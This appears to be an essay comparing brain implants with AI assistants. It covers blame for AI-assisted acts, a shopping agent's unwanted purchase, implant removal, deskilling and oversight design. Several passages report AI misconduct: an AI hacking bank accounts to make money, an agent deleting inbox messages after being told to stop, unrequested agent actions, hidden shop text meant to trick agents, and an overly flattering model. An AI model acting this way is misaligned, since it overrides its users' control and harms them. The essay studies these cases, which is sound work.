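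Participants gave Robin less credit when Robin used the ordinary model, by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore. Using the model did not significantly reduce blame in any country, and British participants blamed Robin about 11 points more than if Robin had written the post alone.

Earp and colleagues think this is because people earn credit through effort, skill or originality, which a language model can replace, but can be blamed for carelessness alone. Robin was equally careless whether the skimmed post was written by the model or by hand. "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," one American participant wrote. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes the result for users as "losing on both sides".

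The judgement seems fair to Robin, who had every chance to read the post properly. It would be less fair to someone whose assistant published the post while they slept.

When the model was trained on Robin's own writing, participants gave Robin about as much credit as for unaided work, reasoning that the post was based on Robin's ideas. People may therefore give generous credit to users whose assistants learn their style, even when the assistant supplied the idea and only the style is the user's.

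Observers judge differently when the AI chooses the harmful step itself. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Their average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. Unlike Robin, who had approved the harmful text, this user had set a harmless goal.

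That experiment included no questions about the developer. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some people blamed the programmer for an AI's bad behavior, while others blamed the user for giving unclear instructions or failing to switch to another AI. People may also judge who is to blame separately from who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

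### "He decided at that moment"

An AI that seems to have a will of its own is easy to blame, and some people feel that even a system they built has one. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions that could, for example, wake on a timer or use tools. Nine regarded theirs as a romantic partner. One woman had once mentioned her regret about a school she never attended. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked, which moved her. "Waking him up was programmed," she said, but what it did next "was something he decided at that moment."

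Still, while the owners could credit their companions with choices, they took responsibility for the consequences and for what the companions were allowed to do. One required confirmation before her companion ordered takeout. Another had hers delete and revise a forum post that revealed her occupation. After a third owner's companion changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection, she let it read files but not edit them.

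Feng and colleagues also inspected the code and instructions of twelve open-source companion and assistant projects. In some, the program blocks unwanted messages under set conditions. In others, the language model is only given a written instruction to hold back. One project sends whatever the model writes unless the model produces a special marker for silence. The user can't tell these designs apart in conversation, but an unwanted message may have a different cause in each. In the first, the developer's checks may have missed a case. In the second, the model may have failed to follow its instruction. In the third, the software may have worked as intended.

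For this reason, Feng and colleagues base accountability on what an agent is allowed to remember, start and do, and on whether users can inspect and enforce those settings. They studied a small and unusual group and did not run the software, but their approach has a practical advantage. We can find out who set the timer and who decided that the companion should send messages by default, even if we can't settle what the companion "wanted".

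### An unwanted vacuum cleaner

Suppose Marta lets her assistant buy household goods for up to $200 without asking. This gives it more freedom than ChatGPT's Wallet feature, which completes purchases with the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Marta complains in an email that her vacuum cleaner has broken, and the assistant orders a new one for $180 from a shop that does not accept returns. She would have refused, because her sister had already offered her a spare in a message the assistant could read.

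Marta did not choose this vacuum cleaner or know about the purchase in time to stop it. But she chose to let the assistant buy things unasked, and she could expect it to occasionally buy something she didn't want. She is like the epilepsy patient without a warning light, who agreed to the arrangement but not to each thing that happens under it. She would be more responsible if the assistant had made unwanted purchases twice before and she had left the permission unchanged.

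The developer seems more responsible than Marta for this mistake. It could have made the assistant check her messages for a reason not to buy, or avoid shops that refuse returns. It could also foresee such mistakes better than Marta, because it can learn from many customers' complaints. If the developer takes a cut of each sale, as Meta plans to do with Muse, it also profits when the assistant buys too readily.

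The payment service carried out what looked like a valid order. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. The service would deserve blame if it had promised to enforce a limit and let a larger payment through, but the $180 payment was within Marta's limit.

The shop knew nothing about the sister and had no reason to doubt the order. It did nothing wrong by filling it, though we might think less of the shop if it refused to take back the unopened box after Marta explained. If the shop had hidden text on its page to trick AI agents into buying, most of the blame would be the shop's.

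### What the law says about the purchase

Most US states have adopted a version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can also form one with a person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably commit their users to purchases. The act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes, but an online shop and its customer normally have.

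Marta therefore probably has to pay. Her assistant stayed within the permission she gave it, which lawyers call actual authority. Even if it had spent $900, she might still be bound through apparent authority, which depends on what the seller could reasonably believe. *Delegating to Machines*, a presentation, explains that a shop may reasonably trust an order placed through the customer's own account, although courts have yet to decide how far this applies to AI agents. The act also lets people escape some contracts they made by mistake if they had no chance to correct the error. That rule seems better suited to someone who typed 10 instead of 1 than to Marta, whose assistant placed the order it had selected.

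The summary of Wagman's (2026) opinion piece, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, states that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." This distinction describes Marta's moral complaint well. She had agreed to the spending limit but had not thought about who would decide whether she needed a vacuum cleaner. The distinction is of little help to her under contract law.

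Marta could dispute the charge with her bank. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* warns sellers that it can be hard to prove afterwards what a customer authorized, and that they may bear the cost of disputed purchases in the meantime. A Google payment system records what information each party received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) says the system doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. Marta may also have weakened her own protection. The website State of AI suggests that some federal safeguards for debit payments may not cover customers who voluntarily gave an agent their login details, though it found no court ruling on this.

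In the most prominent recent case, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over access to its website. Perplexity's agent entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts on their behalf. In March 2026 a trial court found that this might break computer-access laws even though the customers had agreed, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit disagreed on 4 August, holding that the person directing the agent is the one who accesses the site.

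The court compared the agent to a web browser, according to Forkast's *The 9th Circuit’s browser analogy leaves a liability vacuum*. Apple does not visit Amazon when someone opens the site in Safari. The comparison works for entering an account, but less well for Marta's purchase of a vacuum cleaner, because Safari does not decide what its user needs. The ruling does not require courts to extend the comparison to such purchases. The appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings and left room for claims based on contracts or wrongful harm, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). The developer of Marta's agent could therefore still owe her something.

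### Nobody, or several people?

Some philosophers argue that learning machines create responsibility gaps, in which harm occurs but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Others think responsibility in such cases is shared rather than missing. Kögel and colleagues lean towards the second view because they find it problematic to assign the whole result to a single agent when the person's and the device's contributions are so intertwined.

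The first view fits some cases of unforeseen behavior. Suppose the woman's stimulator makes her euphoric for the first time, even though its designers tested it thoroughly and her doctor monitored it carefully. She could not control it, and the others had no reason to expect it, so perhaps nobody is to blame for that first episode. But once the doctor knows about the effect, people can be held responsible for what follows, because leaving the device as it is becomes a choice, and so does selling the same design to the next patient.

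Marta's purchase fits the second view better, because she, the developer and perhaps the seller could each have prevented it. But people who share responsibility may each be fully responsible, rather than responsible for a portion, as in Frankfurt's example of the two light switches. Likewise, a user who sets the dial to "maximize profit" is just as guilty even though a company sold a program that lies on request.

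Sometimes one party is responsible for nearly everything. The cyclist who ignores a reliable red light cannot blame the implant for the collision, and Robin cannot blame the language model for a post that Robin published after barely reading it. It would be just as wrong to blame a patient for a defect the manufacturer concealed.

People can also owe money without deserving blame. A company could compensate the euphoric woman for what she spent even if nobody had been careless, and Marta may owe $180 for a vacuum cleaner she did not choose. So having to answer for a choice doesn't show that the choice was one's own. Nadia can fairly blame Joel for letting software reply to his friends, but she shouldn't conclude from the refusal that he didn't want to see her.

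## What happens when the implant or the assistant is taken away?

Patients such as Adrian and Janet had to get used to living with a device. Rita Leggett had to get used to living without one. Leggett, an Australian woman, has had epilepsy since early childhood. From the age of 18 she had a seizure about once a week and never knew when the next would come, so she couldn't drive or swim. One fall broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. After another seizure put her in hospital, people accused her teenage sons of beating her, according to The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*

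In November 2010, when she was 49, she joined the first human trial of an implant that was supposed to predict seizures. NeuroVista, a Seattle company, developed the implant, and 15 people in Australia received one.

### How the warnings worked

A surgeon laid a silicone strip with 16 electrodes across the surface of Leggett's brain and ran wires under her skin to a unit in her chest. The unit sent recordings of her brain activity to a handheld device she carried. At first, the participants' recordings looked like neither normal brain activity nor epilepsy, because their brains were still reacting to the surgery. The researchers almost gave up on the trial, but the recordings settled after a couple of months. Once the implant had recorded about half a dozen of Leggett's typical seizures, the researchers could tune its algorithm to her brain.

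Her first warning came at the hairdresser. A red light meant she had about fifteen minutes, so she went home and got into bed. From then on she took medication whenever the light came on, early enough for it to work, and she stopped having seizures.

The implant read her brain activity and warned her, but it delivered no current, and she decided what to do. In these respects it was more like an AI assistant than any of the stimulators are. If it changed how she saw herself, it did so by giving her information she could act on, so we can't attribute the change to electrical stimulation, which an AI assistant doesn't use.

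### "It was me, it became me"

Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the participants, including Leggett, whom they call Patient 6. The device felt alien to her at first, but she had to keep it near her even at night, like a teddy bear, and it gradually became part of her. "It was me, it became me," she said, adding that with it she had found herself.

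Much of what she described was practical. She could shower or bake without danger, slept better, and could make decisions without worrying about what might happen. The implant seems to have given her more autonomy by any ordinary standard. Gilbert and colleagues are more cautious about her feeling that nothing could stop her, which they consider a possible sign of a distorted view of her own abilities. They add that interviews alone can't establish how accurate such feelings are.

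Four of the six, including Leggett, said the device gave them more confidence or control. One mostly ignored it, and one felt it left her with no control. Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22, told The New Yorker that she had coped with epilepsy by thinking about it as little as possible, and now a light flashed at her all day. The device was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed, and was enormously relieved when surgeons removed the implant.

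The predictions worked very well for only three of the ten people who completed the trial, including Leggett, so her experience was not typical.

### The company runs out of money

By 2013, NeuroVista had spent $70 million and could not find new investors. Leggett's neurologist told her the implant would have to come out. The company would no longer exist to help her if the battery ran down, a wire broke or the wound became infected.

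A woman in a brain implant trial tried to buy her device and was the last participant to give it up, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. Her husband looked into a second mortgage so that she could keep it. The trial team sympathized and let her keep it as long as they could, but she eventually agreed to surgery to remove it.

She lost the warnings that had let her take her medication in time. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* that she also felt confused, disoriented and anxious after the operation, and described switching off the device as "the beginning of a mourning period". Nobody offered her counselling. When a reporter visited her in January 2020, more than six years after she had lost the implant, she began to cry as soon as the conversation turned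 to it.

### Did the removal violate her rights?

Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, argue that removing the implant violated three of the proposed "neurorights". Cognitive liberty covers both control over one's own mind and freedom from coercion. Mental integrity protects people from unauthorized interference that harms their minds, and psychological continuity protects the mental states that make up someone's identity. Legal scholars disagree about whether neurorights are needed as separate human rights.

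When the implant was removed, she lost either part of her mind or something her ability to plan and decide relied on, and the argument holds in both cases. Her claim would be stronger if the implant was literally part of her mind, though, because the right to mental integrity might then protect the device itself, as *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* suggests.

Leggett's case fits the original definition of the right to mental integrity poorly. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) required that somebody directly access and manipulate a person's neural signals without permission and cause harm. Leggett's implant only recorded signals, so removing it didn't manipulate them, and she had given permission. *The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) proposes a broader definition that covers nonconsensual interference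 that bypasses the person's reasoning and causes mental harm, even if it doesn't act directly on the brain. Cassinadri also separates harm to what Leggett could do from harm to how she felt. A patient who had no feelings for the device would still suffer harm to what they could do if surgeons removed it.

Whether she consented to the removal is less clear than whether it harmed her. Trial participants usually sign a form agreeing that surgeons will remove the implant when the study ends, but nobody can know before the operation what it is like to live with such a device and depend on it. *Consent in flux* distinguishes whether that agreement was valid when signed from whether it still has authority years later. It argues that even a valid agreement should not settle the matter if the device has since become part of how the person acts and sees themselves.

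Leggett agreed again at the end, but refusing would have left her with an unsupported device in her head. Cassinadri and Ienca see this as coercion. The Dutch patient's case suggests that having two bad options does not always make a choice forced. But his options were bad because of his illness, whereas Leggett faced hers because a company had implanted a device it could no longer support.

It is also unclear who violated her rights. The surgeons protected her from a real danger. NeuroVista withheld support because it had no money left, not to pressure her. Cassinadri and Ienca acknowledge that sponsors and researchers have no legal duty to maintain an implant unless the trial agreement includes one. Their argument therefore seems more convincing as a reason to arrange continued support before surgery than as an accusation against the people who removed the implant.

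Ownership of implants is also unsettled. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) raises the question of whether a manufacturer should keep its property rights over a device that has become part of the user's body. If Leggett had owned her implant outright, she could have refused to return it, but she still could not have repaired it.

The argument may also apply too broadly. If people have a right to keep a device because their abilities and sense of self depend on it, they could have the same right to an app. A company might then violate its customers' rights by closing an unprofitable product. We could avoid this by limiting the right to devices inside the body, but Cassinadri and Ienca's argument relies mainly on what the device did for Leggett's mind, and much less on where it was.

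### Why surgeons remove implants, and who pays

Few removals resemble hers. Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications, two-thirds of them about DBS, from searches in September 2023. Eighty-three gave medical complications, most often infection, as a reason for removing all or part of a device. Forty-four mentioned hardware faults such as broken cables, and 26 mentioned a lack of benefit. Only six reported removal because of changes in thinking or behavior. These figures count publications, not patients, so we can't conclude that 83% of removals follow a complication. In 44 publications, "explantation" could also mean replacing the device or its battery, so the patient did not always lose the device for good.

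Doctors and patients may disagree about what counts as a benefit. One woman's stimulator did nothing for her OCD but made her happier, and she asked to keep it on. Another woman, who had depression, refused to have her stimulator removed, although her doctors wanted to remove it because it had not helped and might have contributed to suicide attempts. Some ethicists hold that removing an implant against a patient's wishes violates their bodily integrity, even when there is a medical reason, and that consent to an implant never includes consent to its removal. Vooijs and colleagues reply that this view seems to overlook doctors' duty to avoid unnecessary harm.

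Only seven of the publications discussed identity, and none systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after removal. So we don't know how often people feel a loss like Leggett's. She may be a rare case, or other patients may have felt the same loss but never been asked about it. Nobody had asked Leggett until the philosopher Frederic Gilbert first phoned her, two years after the operation.

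Patients may have to pay either to keep an implant or to have it removed. In one study, removing a DBS system cost an average of $12,729. Insurers do not generally cover experimental implants, so someone who volunteered for a trial and got no benefit may have to pay to have the device taken out. Ethicists disagree about how much researchers owe trial volunteers. Some want continued access for everyone who benefits, while others fear that the cost of lifelong care would prevent researchers from running trials.

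A failing company can also leave people with an implant that nobody supports. Second Sight, a California company, made the Argus II, which gave some blind people a crude form of vision by sending signals from a camera on their glasses to electrodes on the retina. Strickland and Harris (2022), in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, reported that more than 350 people had received the company's retinal implants before it stopped making them and nearly went out of business. When one man's external processor broke in 2020, the company could not help him, and he got a replacement only by asking doctors and other patients. These users kept their implants, as Leggett had wanted to do, but a broken part could end any user's artificial sight.

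### Four kinds of loss

Leggett lost several things at once, but these losses do not always occur together. A person can lose a function the device performed for them, a skill they used to have themselves, a part of their identity that the device helped form, or a stored history or relationship they built up with the device over time.

One way to separate these losses is to imagine that the person immediately gets a new device of the same kind.

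| Loss | In Leggett's case | For the user of an assistant | Would a new device restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Warnings before seizures | Answered mail, watched bills, booked appointments | Mostly, once it is set up |
| Skill | Probably none, as she never could predict her seizures | Writing, deciding or checking facts unaided | No, though it might hide the loss |
| Part of one's identity | The confident person she had become | Whoever the user had become with its help | Perhaps |
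| Stored history or relationship | An algorithm tuned to her brain, and three years together | Memories, habits, a familiar way of talking | Only what the user can transfer |

Losing a function is usually more dangerous for people with implants than for people who use assistants. Some people with Parkinson's disease have had severe crises after their brain stimulation stopped. Their heart rate and blood pressure became unstable, and they ended up near death in intensive care. Vooijs and colleagues mention two patients who had such a crisis because they could not afford to replace their stimulators. An office worker whose assistant shuts down can usually do the work by hand or switch to a competitor. The danger is greater if the assistant was keeping track of something its user had stopped thinking about, such as the renewal date of a health permit. The user might not notice until the permit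 had expired.

### Working alone after ten minutes with AI

The experiments on AI mostly concern skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone was given 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the result. The AI was then removed without warning, and they worked on the last three alone. The control group worked alone throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

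The second experiment used fractions again, and the third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows the average results for the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment (people analyzed) | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
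| 2. Fractions, with a pretest (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skip rates in the second experiment, where a gap that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.24).

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure that everyone left could do basic fractions, but people with AI could pass by copying answers. The control group shrank from 163 people to 120, while the AI group shrank only from 191 to 185, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took without AI, and both groups lost about 12% of their members. They also gave the control group a sidebar that disappeared,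 in case the change to the screen was itself distracting. With these corrections, the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

People who asked the AI for answers did worse than those who asked it for hints or clarification. At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers directly. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

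Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these results can't show whether asking for hints does less harm than asking for answers. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI, solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had help from the AI, so the people who ignored it were most likely better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The pretest showed no such difference, but it consisted of three easy problems. To find out whether hints are better, researchers would have to assign people to an AI that gives only hints.

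Ten minutes is also too short for anybody to forget how to add fractions. The control group had just practiced on harder and harder problems, while the AI group had mostly missed that practice, so part of the gap is probably because the AI group learned less. The skipped problems suggest that motivation fell as well. Liu and colleagues think that people who have just watched an AI finish a problem in seconds may come to see ordinary effort as excessive. They also think that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments tested neither, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

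Other experiments suggest the effect can last longer. Liu and colleagues cite research by Bastani and others in which high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. These students were still learning the material, so their results do not show whether AI can erode a skill someone has already mastered.

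### Doctors who had learned the skill already

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) come closer to answering that in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of records from four centers in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Experienced doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without AI.

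If the AI caused this, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. They may have become used to waiting for the computer to point something out. But nobody randomly assigned patients to the two periods, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even when the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found on their own before it arrived. Unless the AI made them worse even while they were using it, something else probably changed too, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload.

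The study is therefore a reason to worry about deskilling, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. A stronger test would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine similar patients without it.

### Does it matter, if the tool is still there?

One might reply that losing a skill is harmless as long as the tool is available. Few of us could light a fire without matches, and hardly anyone minds. If a doctor finds more adenomas with AI than without it, patients may care more about the result than about how well the doctor does alone.

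The reply works for many of the things assistants do. If Marta forgets how to compare vacuum cleaner prices because her assistant always does it, she loses very little. If the assistant fails one day, she can relearn the skill in an afternoon or overpay by a few dollars.

It fails when someone needs the skill immediately and the tool is unavailable, for example if a hospital's AI goes down during a colonoscopy. It also fails for children who have not yet learned the skill. Liu and colleagues accept that a machine could do fractions for anyone, but argue that people who never master fractions will have trouble with algebra, just as people who can't read closely will have trouble judging an argument.

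It also fails when we need the skill to supervise the tool. A doctor who can no longer recognize an adenoma can't tell when the AI has missed one. Similarly, a user who has stopped thinking about which invitations to accept will struggle to notice when the assistant chooses badly. Because the tool is still available, this failure, unlike a power cut, can go unnoticed for years.

Deciding for oneself also differs from skills such as lighting a fire, because people value it for more than its results. If Joel relies on his assistant to decide whom to see, he may eventually find it hard to say which friends he would miss, even if the assistant never breaks down. No experiment has tested whether this happens. Liu's participants became less willing to work on fractions and reading questions, but that effect may not carry over to decisions people care about.

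### Losing GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no warning. Many users protested, and within days paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o again. OpenAI permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company said that by then only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 social media posts protesting the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o and found that the new model did not do the same job. Others described losing a companion with a personality of its own. Lai also found that being denied a choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. The posts come from people who were upset enough to join a campaign, so they can't be used to estimate how many users grieved or for how long. They do show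 that the withdrawal caused at least two kinds of loss, and that a better model could make up only for the disruption to people's work.

These users still had their old conversations, and ChatGPT still had its memories of them, but a different model now replied. A user can therefore lose the relationship even when the history is still stored.

An earlier change to a companion app had a similar effect. In February 2023, Replika, an app that lets people create an AI friend or partner, stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role play. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that users felt their companion had become somebody else. The more they felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. Users also expected to mourn their companion more than they would mourn other products. The paper supports its analysis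 of users' reactions with experiments, so its conclusions do not rest only on posts by the angriest customers. The company later restored the feature for existing users, but Leggett never had the option of getting her implant back.

Banks (2024), in *Deletion, departure, death*, surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in September 2023. Some experienced the closure as a death, while others saw it as the end of a piece of software. Some tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The sample is small and self-selected, but the range of reactions resembles that in the NeuroVista trial, where Leggett mourned her device and Galvin was glad to be rid of it.

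Grief shows that someone felt a real loss, but not that what they lost was good for them. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and as we have seen, people tend to approve of conversations in which a chatbot takes over their judgement. Leggett had firmer grounds for her grief, since her device gave warnings she could check against her seizures. A user who misses an assistant's praise has no similar way to check whether they deserved it.

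The companion users also mostly described losing somebody else, while Leggett felt that she had lost part of herself. The broken identity that De Freitas and colleagues describe is the chatbot's, not the user's. These studies are therefore good evidence of lost relationships, but they give little reason to think that the users had become different people. Something closer to Leggett's experience might happen to a shy person who began speaking up at work with an assistant's help and then lost the assistant. That would depend partly on whether they had learned to speak up on their own or still needed the assistant to do it.

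### What a user can take along

Always-on assistants such as Muse, dots and Duet collect a history much as Leggett's implant did. The user could copy the facts in it, such as a friend's allergy or the date a lease ends, to a new assistant. What the assistant has inferred from hundreds of approvals and corrections is harder to move, because it may not exist as a readable list.

Ana would lose little if her assistant were shut down, because it would take her only a minute to give the next one her rule about evenings. Joel never told his assistant how to choose between invitations. It worked out a pattern from his past refusals, and he may not know what the pattern is. To replace his assistant, he would have to either let a new one learn from his behavior for another year or decide for himself which friends he wants to see.

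## What oversight would keep the user the author of the choice?

Several people have to agree before a surgeon puts electrodes in a patient's brain. Joel gave his assistant access to his mail in a few minutes, and nobody asked him why he wanted to. The table compares the patient's protections with Joel's.

| | Implant patient | Assistant's user |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Doctors check the diagnosis, mood and expectations, and turn some people down | An age limit, and sometimes a subscription |
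| Informed consent | A doctor explains the risks and alternatives before the patient signs | Terms of service and permission screens |
| Adjustment | A clinician changes the settings and watches the effect | The user changes the settings alone, and the company can change the model for everyone |
| Ethics review | A committee must approve any trial | In the United States, a company can usually test a new version on its customers without one |
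| Follow-up | Regular visits, often with a relative | Usually none, unless the user contacts the company |

Patients value this attention. For *Patient, Caregiver, and Decliner Perspectives on Whether to Enroll*, Outram, Muñoz and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 patients in trials of closed-loop stimulation and 20 of their caregivers. Eleven of the 41 mentioned the benefits of being in a study, often because they expected the staff to monitor the patient more closely.

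All these protections can fail, though. Doctors could not tell from screening that the Dutch patient would become manic three years later. Consent is weaker when a patient is desperate. One patient, after about 13 years of illness, told Outram and colleagues that "anything's worth trying at this point". Someone in that position can understand every risk on the form and still give the risks little weight. Clinicians depend on what patients report, and the two people with hypomania had no complaints. Ethics committees approved the NeuroVista trial, but that did not help Rita Leggett when the company ran out of money.

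Closed-loop devices make consent harder still. In *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano describe a patient who signed a consent form almost two years ago. The device has since received two updates, so it no longer runs the program named on the form. They worry most about a device that slowly gets worse, because neither the patient nor the surgeon may notice for months. An assistant's user is in a similar position whenever the company replaces the model but, unlike the patient, has no appointment in three months where someone might ask how things are going.

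### Patients wanted less control after surgery

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, expected patients to want more control of their stimulators after surgery than before. Before surgery, they asked 52 people with Parkinson's disease to rate from 0 to 10 how much control they wanted over the settings and how much control they had over their lives. They repeated the questions with 47 people three months after surgery and 45 people six months after.

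The patients' sense of control over their lives rose (p = 0.004), but they wanted less control of the stimulator (p < 0.001). Neither change correlated with the improvement in their movement. Patients whose sense of control over their lives rose more tended to want less control of the stimulator, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.31).

The interviews help explain this. The table covers the 39 people with complete recordings. Many gave reasons for more than one arrangement, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

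| Gave reasons for wanting | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control of the settings | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| No control beyond switching it on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

Patients who wanted no control said they trusted the team, were happy with how the device worked, or were afraid of harming themselves. Evidently a person can let the team control a device's settings and still feel more in charge of their life, which is what they had wanted from the device.

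But these patients were handing control to a trained person who asked how they felt and then changed the settings. They also had fixed-setting stimulators for a movement disorder, so the result may not carry over to Ruth's mood controller. It does suggest that oversight of assistants shouldn't depend on users' constant attention, because even people with electrodes in their brains often don't want to give it.

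### Settings and an off switch

Settings let the user decide in advance what an assistant may do. Marta, for example, could have barred hers from shops that refuse returns. An off switch is for situations nobody foresaw, but it has to work whether or not the AI follows instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Her instructions were only more text for the model to interpret, so a reliable switch would use ordinary software to cut off the agent's access to the inbox. It still could not recall a message the agent had already sent.

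Yan also tested whether people are safer with rules they set themselves. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the day's tasks required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that nobody had requested. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

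People who set their own rules had the least protection. In their group, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people approved every action and 46% when a model checked first, though the difference between 60% and 46% was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant usually asked, and they usually said yes.

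The next table shows how often people approved some of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked about them.

| Unrequested action | Approved every action | Model checked first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy the lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
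| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column is high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't see these prompts, which left the more permissive participants. Their absence can't explain why more actions went ahead overall. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a high level of control.

An approved action is not necessarily a mistake, since many travelers would be glad of the call to the airport. The session was also short, nobody's own money was at stake, and the categories were so broad that "ask" was often the sensible choice. Choosing "never" for spending money, for example, would have stopped the assistant from booking a ride the plan required. Yan's experiment did not test narrow rules like Ana's about evenings, which can settle a case without her.

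Settings also take time, and software may misapply them. Yan had a language model sort real tools into categories, and then simulated "never" rules. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

### Approval before consequential acts

If Joel's assistant had needed his approval, he would have seen Nadia's message before the refusal went out. But people who see many approval requests stop reading them.

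The best figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

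Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so people doing real work may be more careful. The lack of risk is a weaker explanation for the decline during the session, because it was the same at the start.

Approvals given out of habit can also mislead an assistant that learns from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An assistant that treats such approvals as signs of what its user likes will learn preferences the user doesn't have.

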